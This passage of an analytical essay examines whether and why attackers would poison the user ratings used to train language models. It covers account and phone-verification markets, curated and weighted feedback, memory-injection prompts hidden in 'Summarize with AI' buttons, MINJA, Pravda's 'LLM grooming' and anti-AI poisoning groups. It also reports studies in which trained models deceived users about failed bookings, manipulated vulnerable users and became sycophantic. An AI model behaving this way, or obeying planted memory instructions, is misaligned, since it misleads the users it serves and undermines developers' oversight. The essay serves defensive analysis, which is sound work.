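"Decisive" fairly describes the campaign against counterfeit software, at least for the months that McCoy and colleagues observed, but it doesn't describe the fight against spam as a whole. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues still described spam as a thriving source of criminal income. One supplier of fake luxury goods, which advertised through manipulated search results, shipped 28,000 items a month in 2013 and 2014, worth perhaps $68 million a year. Spammers also tried to poison Gmail's classifier in late 2017, six years after the campaign against the software sellers began.

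Filtering deserves some of the credit for the decline in bulk advertising. Blocklists had already made it hard to send spam from a few fixed computers, which is one reason spammers turned to botnets. According to Thomas and colleagues, only three to six people in 100,000 clicked on links in spam emails, so a spammer had to send a great many emails. CircleID's 2012 article reports that spammers were sending smaller, more targeted campaigns to avoid attention, and moving to social networks as their customers did. Nobody has separated the effects of filters, takedowns and payment complaints in a controlled comparison, and Commtouch's figures end too early to show how any of them affects spam today.

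Sender authentication has helped with the narrower problem of impersonation. It lets an email provider check that a message comes from the domain it names, which makes it harder to pose as a bank. Gmail and Yahoo have required it from bulk senders since February 2024. But a spammer can buy a new domain for a dollar and authenticate that, so the provider still needs a filter to catch mail from dishonest domain owners.

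Criminals can also switch to a business that doesn't depend on card payments. Fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying $60 to $80 to remove imaginary viruses, earned its sellers about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. Sales stopped abruptly in 2011, after banks and police froze the payments and investigators dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Thomas and colleagues describe its main successor as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Early versions took Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or card numbers, needs no merchant account either. The thieves still have to turn stolen card details into cash, often through people who forward money or goods for them, but researchers know much less about this stage than about the banks behind online pharmacies.

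### What an attacker on a language model would have to buy

The same test can help a developer decide where to resist manipulation of a language model. Suppose a company pays a promotion service to make a chatbot recommend its product. The service needs accounts, a way past any sign-up checks, a supply of requests and ratings, and a way to collect payment. There is little public evidence of a trade in false chatbot ratings, so the best guide is the established market for fake followers, reviews and social media accounts.

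Accounts are a poor chokepoint, because closing fake ones has little lasting effect if sellers can open more. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before the sellers could supply them to spammers, but it did nothing to prevent new registrations, and the sellers were selling accounts again within two weeks. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, an August 2026 report from the security company DomainTools, describes a growing market in bulk accounts and mentions AI platforms among the services that require only an email address to join.

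Thomas and colleagues found that requiring a phone number raised the black-market price of Google accounts from about $30 to as much as $500 per thousand. Google later blocked many free internet phone numbers and restricted some mobile networks that sellers were abusing, which raised the price by another 30% to 40%. Sellers kept supplying verified accounts, using cheap SIM cards from countries such as India and Indonesia.

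More recent prices are low. Researchers tracked the cost of receiving a verification code for more than 500 online services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the study, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". But when the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time.

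An attacker who wants to influence a model's training can use phone numbers from the cheapest country, unless the developer gives less weight to ratings from there. That would also reduce the influence of honest users there. High prices in Japan therefore protect a chatbot only if the developer treats Japanese accounts differently from British ones. Even $4,930 could be a modest marketing expense for a company that expects to gain customers.

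The Cambridge researchers call phone numbers a choke point because every fake account in this market starts with one. Phone numbers only partly meet the stricter test that Levchenko and colleagues used. The Cambridge researchers identified only 17 vendors, but a customer can quickly switch from one to another. A vendor would find it harder to replace its equipment, which can include thousands of SIM cards.

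Governments have started to target these vendors. In October 2025 a European police operation shut down a "SIM farm" network that had supplied numbers from more than 80 countries, as ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* reports. The published Cambridge prices end in July, so they can't show whether numbers became scarcer afterwards. Britain had passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling other countries' numbers. Cutting off one country's numbers is unlikely to deter someone who can use any country's.

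### Paying for promotion

A promotion service has to make itself known to clients, so investigators can find it too. A developer could order a campaign for an invented product, record which accounts praised it, and exclude their ratings from training. The developer might then find more of the service's work by looking for other accounts that behaved the same way. The service would probably start checking its customers, as the online pharmacies did.

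Cutting off payments to a seller of false ratings would be harder. Visa could act against the pill shops because they needed ordinary consumers to pay by card and because its rules banned counterfeit goods. A company buying promotion can pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The Cambridge researchers found that the large sellers of fake accounts often used Russian or Chinese payment systems, over which Visa would have little influence. Selling false ratings would presumably break a chatbot developer's terms of service, but that alone doesn't give a card network a reason to close the seller's account.

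The company that benefits may be easier to punish, because it has a name and customers. A US rule has banned buying and selling fake consumer reviews since October 2024, with fines for violations, and Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025. Both laws address public reviews and endorsements. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply goes privately to the developer, so it is unclear whether either would cover it.

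Investigators would also need proof that somebody had paid for the ratings. Anyone who received spam could follow the link and see what was for sale. By contrast, a chatbot may recommend a brand because of poisoned feedback, honest enthusiasm among users, or the text the model first learned from. The developer has the logs needed to investigate, but an outside brand owner or regulator usually does not.

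Someone who taught a coding assistant to write insecure programs could avoid this market. They might make money months later by breaking into those programs and stealing data or demanding a ransom. The payment would have no visible connection to the original ratings.

### Attackers who sell nothing

Some attackers have no sales that a bank could stop. Governments may want to change what a model tells people about a war or an election, and pranksters may only want to embarrass its developer. But governments do sometimes seem to use commercial suppliers. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The Cambridge researchers attribute this to demand from influence campaigns. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where a foreign account is less conspicuous. Anton Dek, who led the study with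 Roozenbeek, said that state-backed groups often have their own infrastructure but probably outsource some of the work.

Raising the price of accounts would inconvenience some of these groups, but a government can pay more, and pranksters can vote from accounts they already have. The 4chan users who targeted CNN's app didn't need to make money from the campaign.

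## The case for learning only from trusted feedback

A prankster who already has an account can vote for free, however much phone numbers cost, but the developer can choose not to train on that vote. A spam filter can hardly work without its users' reports, whereas a language model can also learn from paid raters, a second model that grades its replies or, like Composer 2.5, simulated programming tasks. If these sources are good enough, letting every account holder influence the weights adds a risk for a fairly small benefit.

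Narrowing the sources of feedback also works against attacks that nobody has recognised, because the developer doesn't need to know who the attackers are or what they want. In the experiments with Zephyr, the attacker wrote a request that produced a false statement and then upvoted the statement. A paid rater who receives somebody else's conversation can upvote a false statement in it but can't write the request that produces one.

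Curated feedback means training signals from chosen or checked sources instead of from any user. Few people have argued for it as a defence against attackers. Most of the evidence for it comes from researchers who wanted a better product or worried that models would learn to manipulate people.

### Forms of curated feedback

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's detailed account of training with paid annotators. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who read conversations or had their own, ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and rewrote poor ones. A reward model trained on the rankings then scored new replies during reinforcement learning.

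Meta also built models to predict how users would react, for instance whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found that the data on users' reactions was still noisy after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons. They used only those two predictions, to help choose replies for the model to imitate. Users' votes therefore still influenced the model's weights, but less directly than in Cursor's loop.

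After the public launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. So a model can keep improving by its developer's standard when users' votes play only a small part. But engagement is a questionable standard, since the sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well on it.

A company can use user data to find a fault and still decide the correction itself. Meta's model sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The company collected failures from live conversations, built training examples from them, and gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. An attacker could waste the staff's time with false complaints about such a fault, but could not decide how the staff corrected it.

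Developers can also take requests from the public and ratings from annotators. Meta found that training on requests sent to its latest model, rather than to earlier ones, produced 10.6% more engagement among people who used the characters at all. But taking requests from the public can let attackers influence training by supplying only requests, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. To keep the data varied, Meta removed near-duplicate requests and limited each character to 3% of the sampled conversations. These rules would also hinder a group that flooded one character with similar messages, though attackers could respond by spreading their requests across many characters and rewording them.

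AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. The developer writes principles, such as "do not endorse a claim without evidence", and the judging model picks whichever of two replies follows them better. This is cheap, and nobody can bribe the judging model. However, if it makes a mistake in one case, it will repeat it in every similar case, and a user may hide instructions to it in the conversation.

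A company that wants to use public ratings can hold them for a month before training on them. In that time it may discover and close fake accounts, and it can delete their votes. Reviewers can also check a sample of the ratings. Gmail could not wait a month to block a phishing campaign, but most improvements to a chatbot are less urgent. The delay does mean training on older data, which matters more for a system like Cursor's that depends on fresh responses.

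Personal memory doesn't change the shared weights, but it can still do harm within one user's conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

### Weighting votes by an account's record

Instead of excluding the public, a developer can give more weight to accounts with a good record. Suppose 1,000 established accounts have a weight of 1 each and 500 new accounts have a weight of 0.05. The new accounts' share of the total is

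(500 × 0.05) / (1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.05) = 25 / 1,025 ≈ 2.4%.

With equal weights, their share would be 33%.

The low weight makes an attack with new accounts 20 times as expensive, but the original price may be tiny. An attacker would need 20,000 new accounts to match the 1,000 established ones. The Cambridge researchers found that verification with a British phone number costs 10 cents on average, so verifying them all would cost about $2,000.

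An attacker can defeat the scheme more easily with older accounts. If the attacker's 500 accounts have existed long enough to earn full weight, they again hold 33% of the total weight. Stolen accounts, which webmail spammers used for their false votes, are even better for the attacker, because each theft also removes an honest rater. If the attacker takes over 500 of the 1,000 established accounts and the 500 new ones are honest, the attacker controls 49% of the total weight.

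The developer could weight an account's feedback by how often it has agreed with trusted raters, instead of by the account's age. But an attacker can have a program rate recipes and spreadsheets honestly for several months, then lie about one product. An honest specialist who disagrees with the raters on one subject would look much the same. New users would also have little influence, even if they come from a country or profession not represented among established users.

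Privacy rules can also make it harder to weight ratings by account. Anthropic removes the user's ID from ratings before using them and does not combine them with that person's other conversations, according to the consumer version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. Under these rules, a company would have to calculate each account's weight before removing the ID and attach only that number to the rating.

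### Harm learned from honest users

Even if every account belonged to an honest person, ratings could still teach a model to do harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, updated the model with KTO (the method used on Zephyr), and repeated the process with the new version.

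The experiments covered four situations. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. In the third, users were undecided about a harmful action, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

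Within a few rounds of training, the model's responses were encouraging drug use and violence, reporting failed bookings as successful, and agreeing with extreme political views. Problematic behaviour also increased in other models with up to 27 billion weights.

In these first tests, every user gave ratings that encouraged bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer sound advice to approval. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. The model could read notes that portrayed one group, the vulnerable users, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other group as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm, but only with them. In one example, a chef admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model praised the "independent" version of him for recognising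 the damage, and told the "gullible" version to assert his dominance.

A small group can have this effect because the model does not have to treat everyone alike. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48.

Encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.01, so training rewards the model for telling the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues compared the result to a backdoor that is triggered by a type of user and that no attacker planted.

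Weighting votes by an account's record would not prevent this. The vulnerable users are real people who may have had their accounts for years, and they rate the replies honestly.

The first of two remedies the researchers tried was to mix in existing examples of safe and unsafe replies, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference between the harmful models' scores and the original's.

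Second, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking experiment, the vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political experiments, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

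The vetoes only screened the users' ratings, and the reward still came from those ratings. The mixed results are therefore a reason to doubt screening, but they are weaker evidence about a system in which a judge with written principles decides the whole reward.

Paid raters are harder to exploit than users. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues noted an exception for raters who chat with the model and reveal something about their character, as some of Meta's annotators did. General tricks are also dangerous. The researchers cited a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' ratings led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

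The simulations included no real users, and Williams and colleagues called the setup with undecided users unrealistic. We therefore don't know how many people would reward a chatbot for manipulating them. Given the 2% result, even a small number would be less reassuring.

### What a model loses without users' ratings

Another team at Meta argued for learning from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that expert annotators follow guidelines and may not share ordinary people's priorities. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts became 9.7% more common when the new reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more common at 0.3.

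The model's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Its tone became bubblier. When the training was pushed too far, the model produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answer. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so a group that gave them constantly would stand out more for how often it voted than for how many members it had. Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial but kept it in the training data, relying on the safety reward to counteract harmful effects. That reward might not penalize a false but harmless-looking claim about a product.

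The hearts were also useful for testing new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained directly to attract hearts, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in how often people gave them (correlation 0.95). A developer could use such a score to hold back an unpopular version without training on it. Attackers who distorted the score might delay a good release or help a bad one get released, but their votes would not directly change the weights.

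Some information may be available only from people doing real work. Cursor found modest improvements in an A/B test after training on live sessions. A paid programmer who rates a suggestion in an unfamiliar project may not know what the project's owner needs. For specialised work, a model developer could recruit volunteers from organisations it knows and train on their sessions. That would keep some of this information, although the volunteers' projects would probably differ from those of other users.

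Users' ratings are free, but annotators' ratings cost money and go out of date. One of Meta's reward models learned from comparisons collected up to September 2024. In live chats, it correctly predicted annotators' choices 61% of the time for the latest batch it had trained on. For batches from the next three months, it was right only 50% to 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Meta therefore had to keep collecting new comparisons.

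### Mistakes and corruption among trusted sources

Trusted raters often disagree. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A trained reward model predicted a randomly selected annotator's choice about 60% of the time. When all three annotators agreed, it predicted their choice about 71% of the time. Training on one label per pair worked about as well as training only on unanimous labels, so honest disagreement did little damage.

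A model can also exploit a reward that came from trusted people. When Meta tested version 12 on users' requests, its reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time. On internal requests the figure was only 43.7%, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained the model too hard on an imperfect reward. It now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

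Bribed raters are more dangerous than careless ones because their errors all favour the same side. Suppose 5% of raters are corrupt and the developer assigns three at random to each pair. All three will be corrupt in about one case in 8,000, and at least two in about one case in 140. Requiring agreement therefore protects well against scattered bribery, at three times the cost, but it protects much less if one dishonest contractor employs all the raters.

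Some raters also have more power than a user with a thumbs-up button. Meta asked annotators to rewrite bad replies, so a corrupt annotator could insert a false statement directly into the training text. Developers can reduce this risk by having a second person check every rewrite.

Curated datasets may contain poison before a developer receives them, as in the *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* experiments. Models that generate training data can also pass on their faults. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of the model's training data. If someone had poisoned one of those earlier models, excluding the public from the next round of training would not remove the problem. A curated source does at least make it easier to record who supplied each example and to exclude that supplier later.

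### What developers disclose

Most large developers still train on data from the public. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined their privacy policies and found that every developer it studied trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Anthropic had been more restrictive. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company did not train on customers' data by default, though it could use a conversation after a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to allow training on much more consumer data.

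The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who gave feedback or permission, as well as data from employees' use of unreleased models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists conversations with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from users who have not opted out, and examples created by vendors and experienced professionals. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with its Gemini apps and data from its own workforce. All three companies combine data from the public with data from people they know, but they do not disclose the proportions.

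Ratings can enter training even when ordinary chats do not. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has a similar exception for business customers. An organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off its members' rating buttons, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* These controls protect privacy but do little against poisoning, because an attacker will give permission. If cautious users refuse, the attacker's share of the data grows.

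Outsiders can learn little about how the companies treat ratings after collecting them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, graded 38 of the EU summaries, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The summaries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not explain whether the companies use ratings as a reward or only to help staff find faults, or whether ratings from established accounts count for more than those from new ones.

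## Who would try to manipulate a model that learns, and why?

A company that trains on public ratings has to guess how many raters will lie. The four views of the filter record suggest different guesses. Gmail's classifier faced at least four large attacks in one winter, so a developer who trusts the comparison with filters should expect attacks to be routine. If attackers are mainly after money, attacks should be rare until someone finds a way to profit from false ratings. But governments and campaigners who never cared about spam filters might want to make a model repeat their claims. A developer who trains only on trusted feedback has less need to estimate how many raters will lie.

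### When an attack is worthwhile

Someone has a reason to attack when

p · v · t > c.

Here p is the probability that the attack changes the model as intended, v is what the change is worth to the attacker each month, and t is the number of months it lasts. The cost, c, covers accounts, effort and the risk of punishment. Suppose a maker of hiking boots expects a chatbot's recommendation to bring in $4,000 of profit a month for the three months before the developer replaces the model. A campaign of false ratings that costs $3,000 is then worth trying only if its chance of success is above 25%.

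A spammer can discover p by experiment. They send a test message to their own account and see within minutes whether it arrives. If ten versions fail, they have lost very little and can send the eleventh to millions of people. The boot maker has to pay for the whole campaign up front and then wait, perhaps for months, for a result. The developer may discard the ratings or never use them as a reward. Even if the next model recommends the boots, the boot maker can't tell whether the ratings were the reason, so it is hard to use one campaign to improve the next.

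Rivals may also share the benefit. A spam link leads to one shop, but a campaign that trains a model to favor leather boots over synthetic ones helps every leather boot maker. If our boot maker has a tenth of that market, its gain falls from $4,000 a month to $400, or $1,200 over three months. The campaign would then lose money even if it were certain to work. Sellers will therefore probably prefer to promote a named product.

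An attacker gains more from manipulating a model that more people use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 100,000 of them asked about hiking boots in a given week, 5,000 people would see the altered recommendation, and they are presumably much more likely to buy boots than people who receive an unwanted email. Fast training also helps the attacker. If a model were retrained as quickly as Cursor's, an attacker could look for a change on the same day and adjust the next batch of ratings, much as a spammer does.

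### Easier ways to change an answer

There are quicker ways to manipulate a chatbot than giving it false ratings. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so anyone who publishes a suitable page may change the answer. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching rather than learning it in training, because developers do not usually train and release a new model in a day.

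| Method | What it changes | How soon the attacker can check | Who gets the altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page found by search | The text the model reads before answering | Within about a day | Anyone whose question leads to the page |
| Planted memory | Notes saved in a user's account | At once, on the attacker's own account | One user for each success |
| Web page collected for training | The model's weights | After the next model's release | Potentially everyone who uses that model |
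| False ratings | The model's weights | After hours or months, depending on the developer | Potentially everyone who uses the new version |

Attackers have the most reason to use ratings where easier methods don't work, such as on a coding assistant that writes a few lines without searching for anything. They might also turn to ratings if developers became better at blocking the other methods. Most of the evidence about attackers' motives comes from web pages and planted memories. That evidence helps identify who wants to influence language models and how much trouble they will take, but it applies only indirectly to ratings.

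### Sellers who want recommendations

The clearest evidence of commercial interest comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

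The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

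A free software package, CiteMET, supplies ready-made code for such buttons, and website plugins do the same job, so c is close to zero. The companies also put their own names in the prompts, which suggests they did not expect punishment. However, Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many users' assistants changed their recommendations. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked.

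Sellers also target Reddit, one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the moderators of a biohacking forum had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling these treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims.

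People also buy votes on Reddit. Its automated systems remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), though many of these may have nothing to do with chatbots. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at two cents and estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate relies on a vendor's advertised price and general data about which posts chatbots cite, so it gives only a rough idea of the cost and doesn't prove that the method works.

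The accounts needed to rate a chatbot's replies could be nearly as cheap. At the prices the Cambridge researchers recorded, a seller could spend about $2 to verify enough British accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples used in some of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. Even if a large service required many times that number, the work, the delay and the uncertain result would probably deter sellers more than the price of accounts.

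### Fraudsters

A fraudster might want an assistant to send people to a fake support line or a shop that never delivers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, which contains hidden text that names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the firm a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

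Forcepoint presented this as a threat model and did not report any financial losses. The method has some laboratory support. In an attack called MINJA, researchers planted false records in an agent's memory using only ordinary requests. They succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, and the records had the intended effect more than 70% of the time. A later paper on agents that handle health records described MINJA's test conditions as idealized.

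A model's weights can store contact details too. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. When given the name of a company from an old press release, the model reliably produced the company's phone number and web address. But a fraudster who used ratings to plant a phone number would need the number to keep working until the next model came out, and victims or phone companies might get it shut down first. Planting security holes in the code a model writes suits a slow attack better, because a flawed program can remain in use after the developer has replaced the model that wrote it.

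### Governments that spread propaganda

The best-known attempt to influence language models for political ends is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that the network targeted chatbots more than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

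NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda websites in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot, and only four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

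NewsGuard's own highly specific prompts produced 14 of the citations, and prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the citations to a shortage of reliable coverage, known as a data void, rather than to successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to warn about it.

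Riddle, a website about Russian politics, argues that the two studies are compatible, since propaganda works best where nothing else is available. This seems right but incomplete. A data void, or lack of other sources, explains why a chatbot uses a Pravda page, but somebody may still have put the page there so that chatbots would use it. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps deliberately. The lower figure is still a better guide to what an ordinary user would see, because few people ask about details that appear only in Pravda stories.

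Both studies tested chatbots that can search the web, so they reveal little about training. DFRLab looked at Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release included all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it.

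DFRLab expected this material to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but it had no suitable model to test. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles. Results for older propaganda were mixed. When the researchers gave Llama the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. They could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its main site. A network linked to the Chinese government accidentally kept most of its articles out of the archive by loading their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

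Even the RT result does not show that Llama would mislead anyone, because a model that can recite an article may still describe the article's claims as false when a user asks about them.

None of these studies looked for governments submitting false ratings. A government would be well placed to do this because it can wait for months, pay for many accounts and often ignore foreign laws. It may also care less about p than a seller does. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. If officials pay a contractor for the number of ratings submitted, the contractor profits whether or not any model changes.

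### Activists who oppose AI

Some opponents of AI want to make models worse in general. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope to do this by feeding future models large amounts of bad information. One project, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026 and tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. Futurism, citing The Register's source, reported that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how those companies select data. It is unknown whether any developer has trained a model on the project's data.

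A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated that he had died of rabies on 7 June. As with the hot-dog article, the summary probably drew on search results, and somebody corrected it. Reddit did not act against the group because it regarded the posts as clearly satirical.

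These activists can click thumbs-down on good answers for free. But they would find it hard to make a whole model noticeably worse this way, because reward models can tolerate many false labels, as Wu found. Activists who agreed on one false claim would need far fewer ratings, and the rabies story suggests that some of them can coordinate.

### Competitors

A company might try to make a model criticise a rival's product, or to damage a rival's model. There is less evidence for this motive than for any other. Microsoft lists "competitor sabotage" among the dangers of planted memories, but its example is an imaginary invoicing service that promotes itself. The black-market forum post about using Google against a competitor shows that some people consider such tactics, but nobody has established who altered the files that misled antivirus companies.

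Sabotage is often a poor investment because other companies share the benefit. If one of five boot makers with equal sales damages another's reputation, only a quarter of the customers who leave will go to the attacker. If it promotes its own boots instead, it gets all the new customers. An established business also has assets to lose in a lawsuit. Sabotage is a better investment in a market with only two serious competitors, where the attacker would get most of the customers who leave.

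### Pranksters and Microsoft's Tay

People often cite Tay as proof that strangers can corrupt a chatbot that learns. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and presented it as a program that learned from conversation. Users of Twitter and 4chan set out to make it say offensive things, and it soon praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

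Many of Tay's offensive tweets came from the command "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat the text that followed. Within minutes of the command's discovery, somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Repeating a sentence does not require changing a model's weights, and there is no clear public evidence that the repeated phrases later appeared in Tay's replies to other people.

Tay produced other offensive replies without the command, but it may have been able to produce them from the beginning. Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that many of the most notorious replies closely copied older text, in one case from a month earlier, and that Tay may not have learned anything after its release. Microsoft did not publish enough about the system to settle the question. Tay is therefore strong evidence that unpaid pranksters will quickly gather to embarrass a company, but very weak evidence that they can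 poison a model's weights.

Pranksters want a visible result. Tay's users could post a screenshot seconds after typing a request, but users' ratings might not affect a model for months, and by then most people would have forgotten the joke. A model that updates every few hours would be a more attractive target for pranksters.

### Users who want a looser or more flattering model

Some users reward behaviour that the developer is trying to prevent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined logs of real conversations, including one in which the user praised the model for answering a jailbreak, a request worded to get round its safety training. If a developer treated every satisfied user as evidence of a good reply, such praise could enter training, though one conversation cannot show how common it is.

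The condition for an attack hardly applies to these people. They already have accounts, clicking takes no effort, and most are probably reacting to the reply without thinking about the next model. A single user has almost no chance of changing that model, and any benefit would be shared with everyone else who wants fewer refusals. But there may be very many of these users, and their ratings all push the model in the same direction without coordination.

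The best evidence that people can affect a model through feedback training involves ordinary users. Their clicks encouraged GPT-4o's sycophancy and the affectionate closing lines of Meta's chatbot, and most of them were presumably sincere. A developer can therefore expect feedback from its own customers to push a model toward such behavior even if no one attacks it.

### Why so few reports prove little

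None of these cases, which date from 2016 to autumn 2026, is a confirmed attack on the feedback used to train a language model. The security company Vectra AI says in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst reports or surveys it checked contained a figure for how common the wider problem of data poisoning is.

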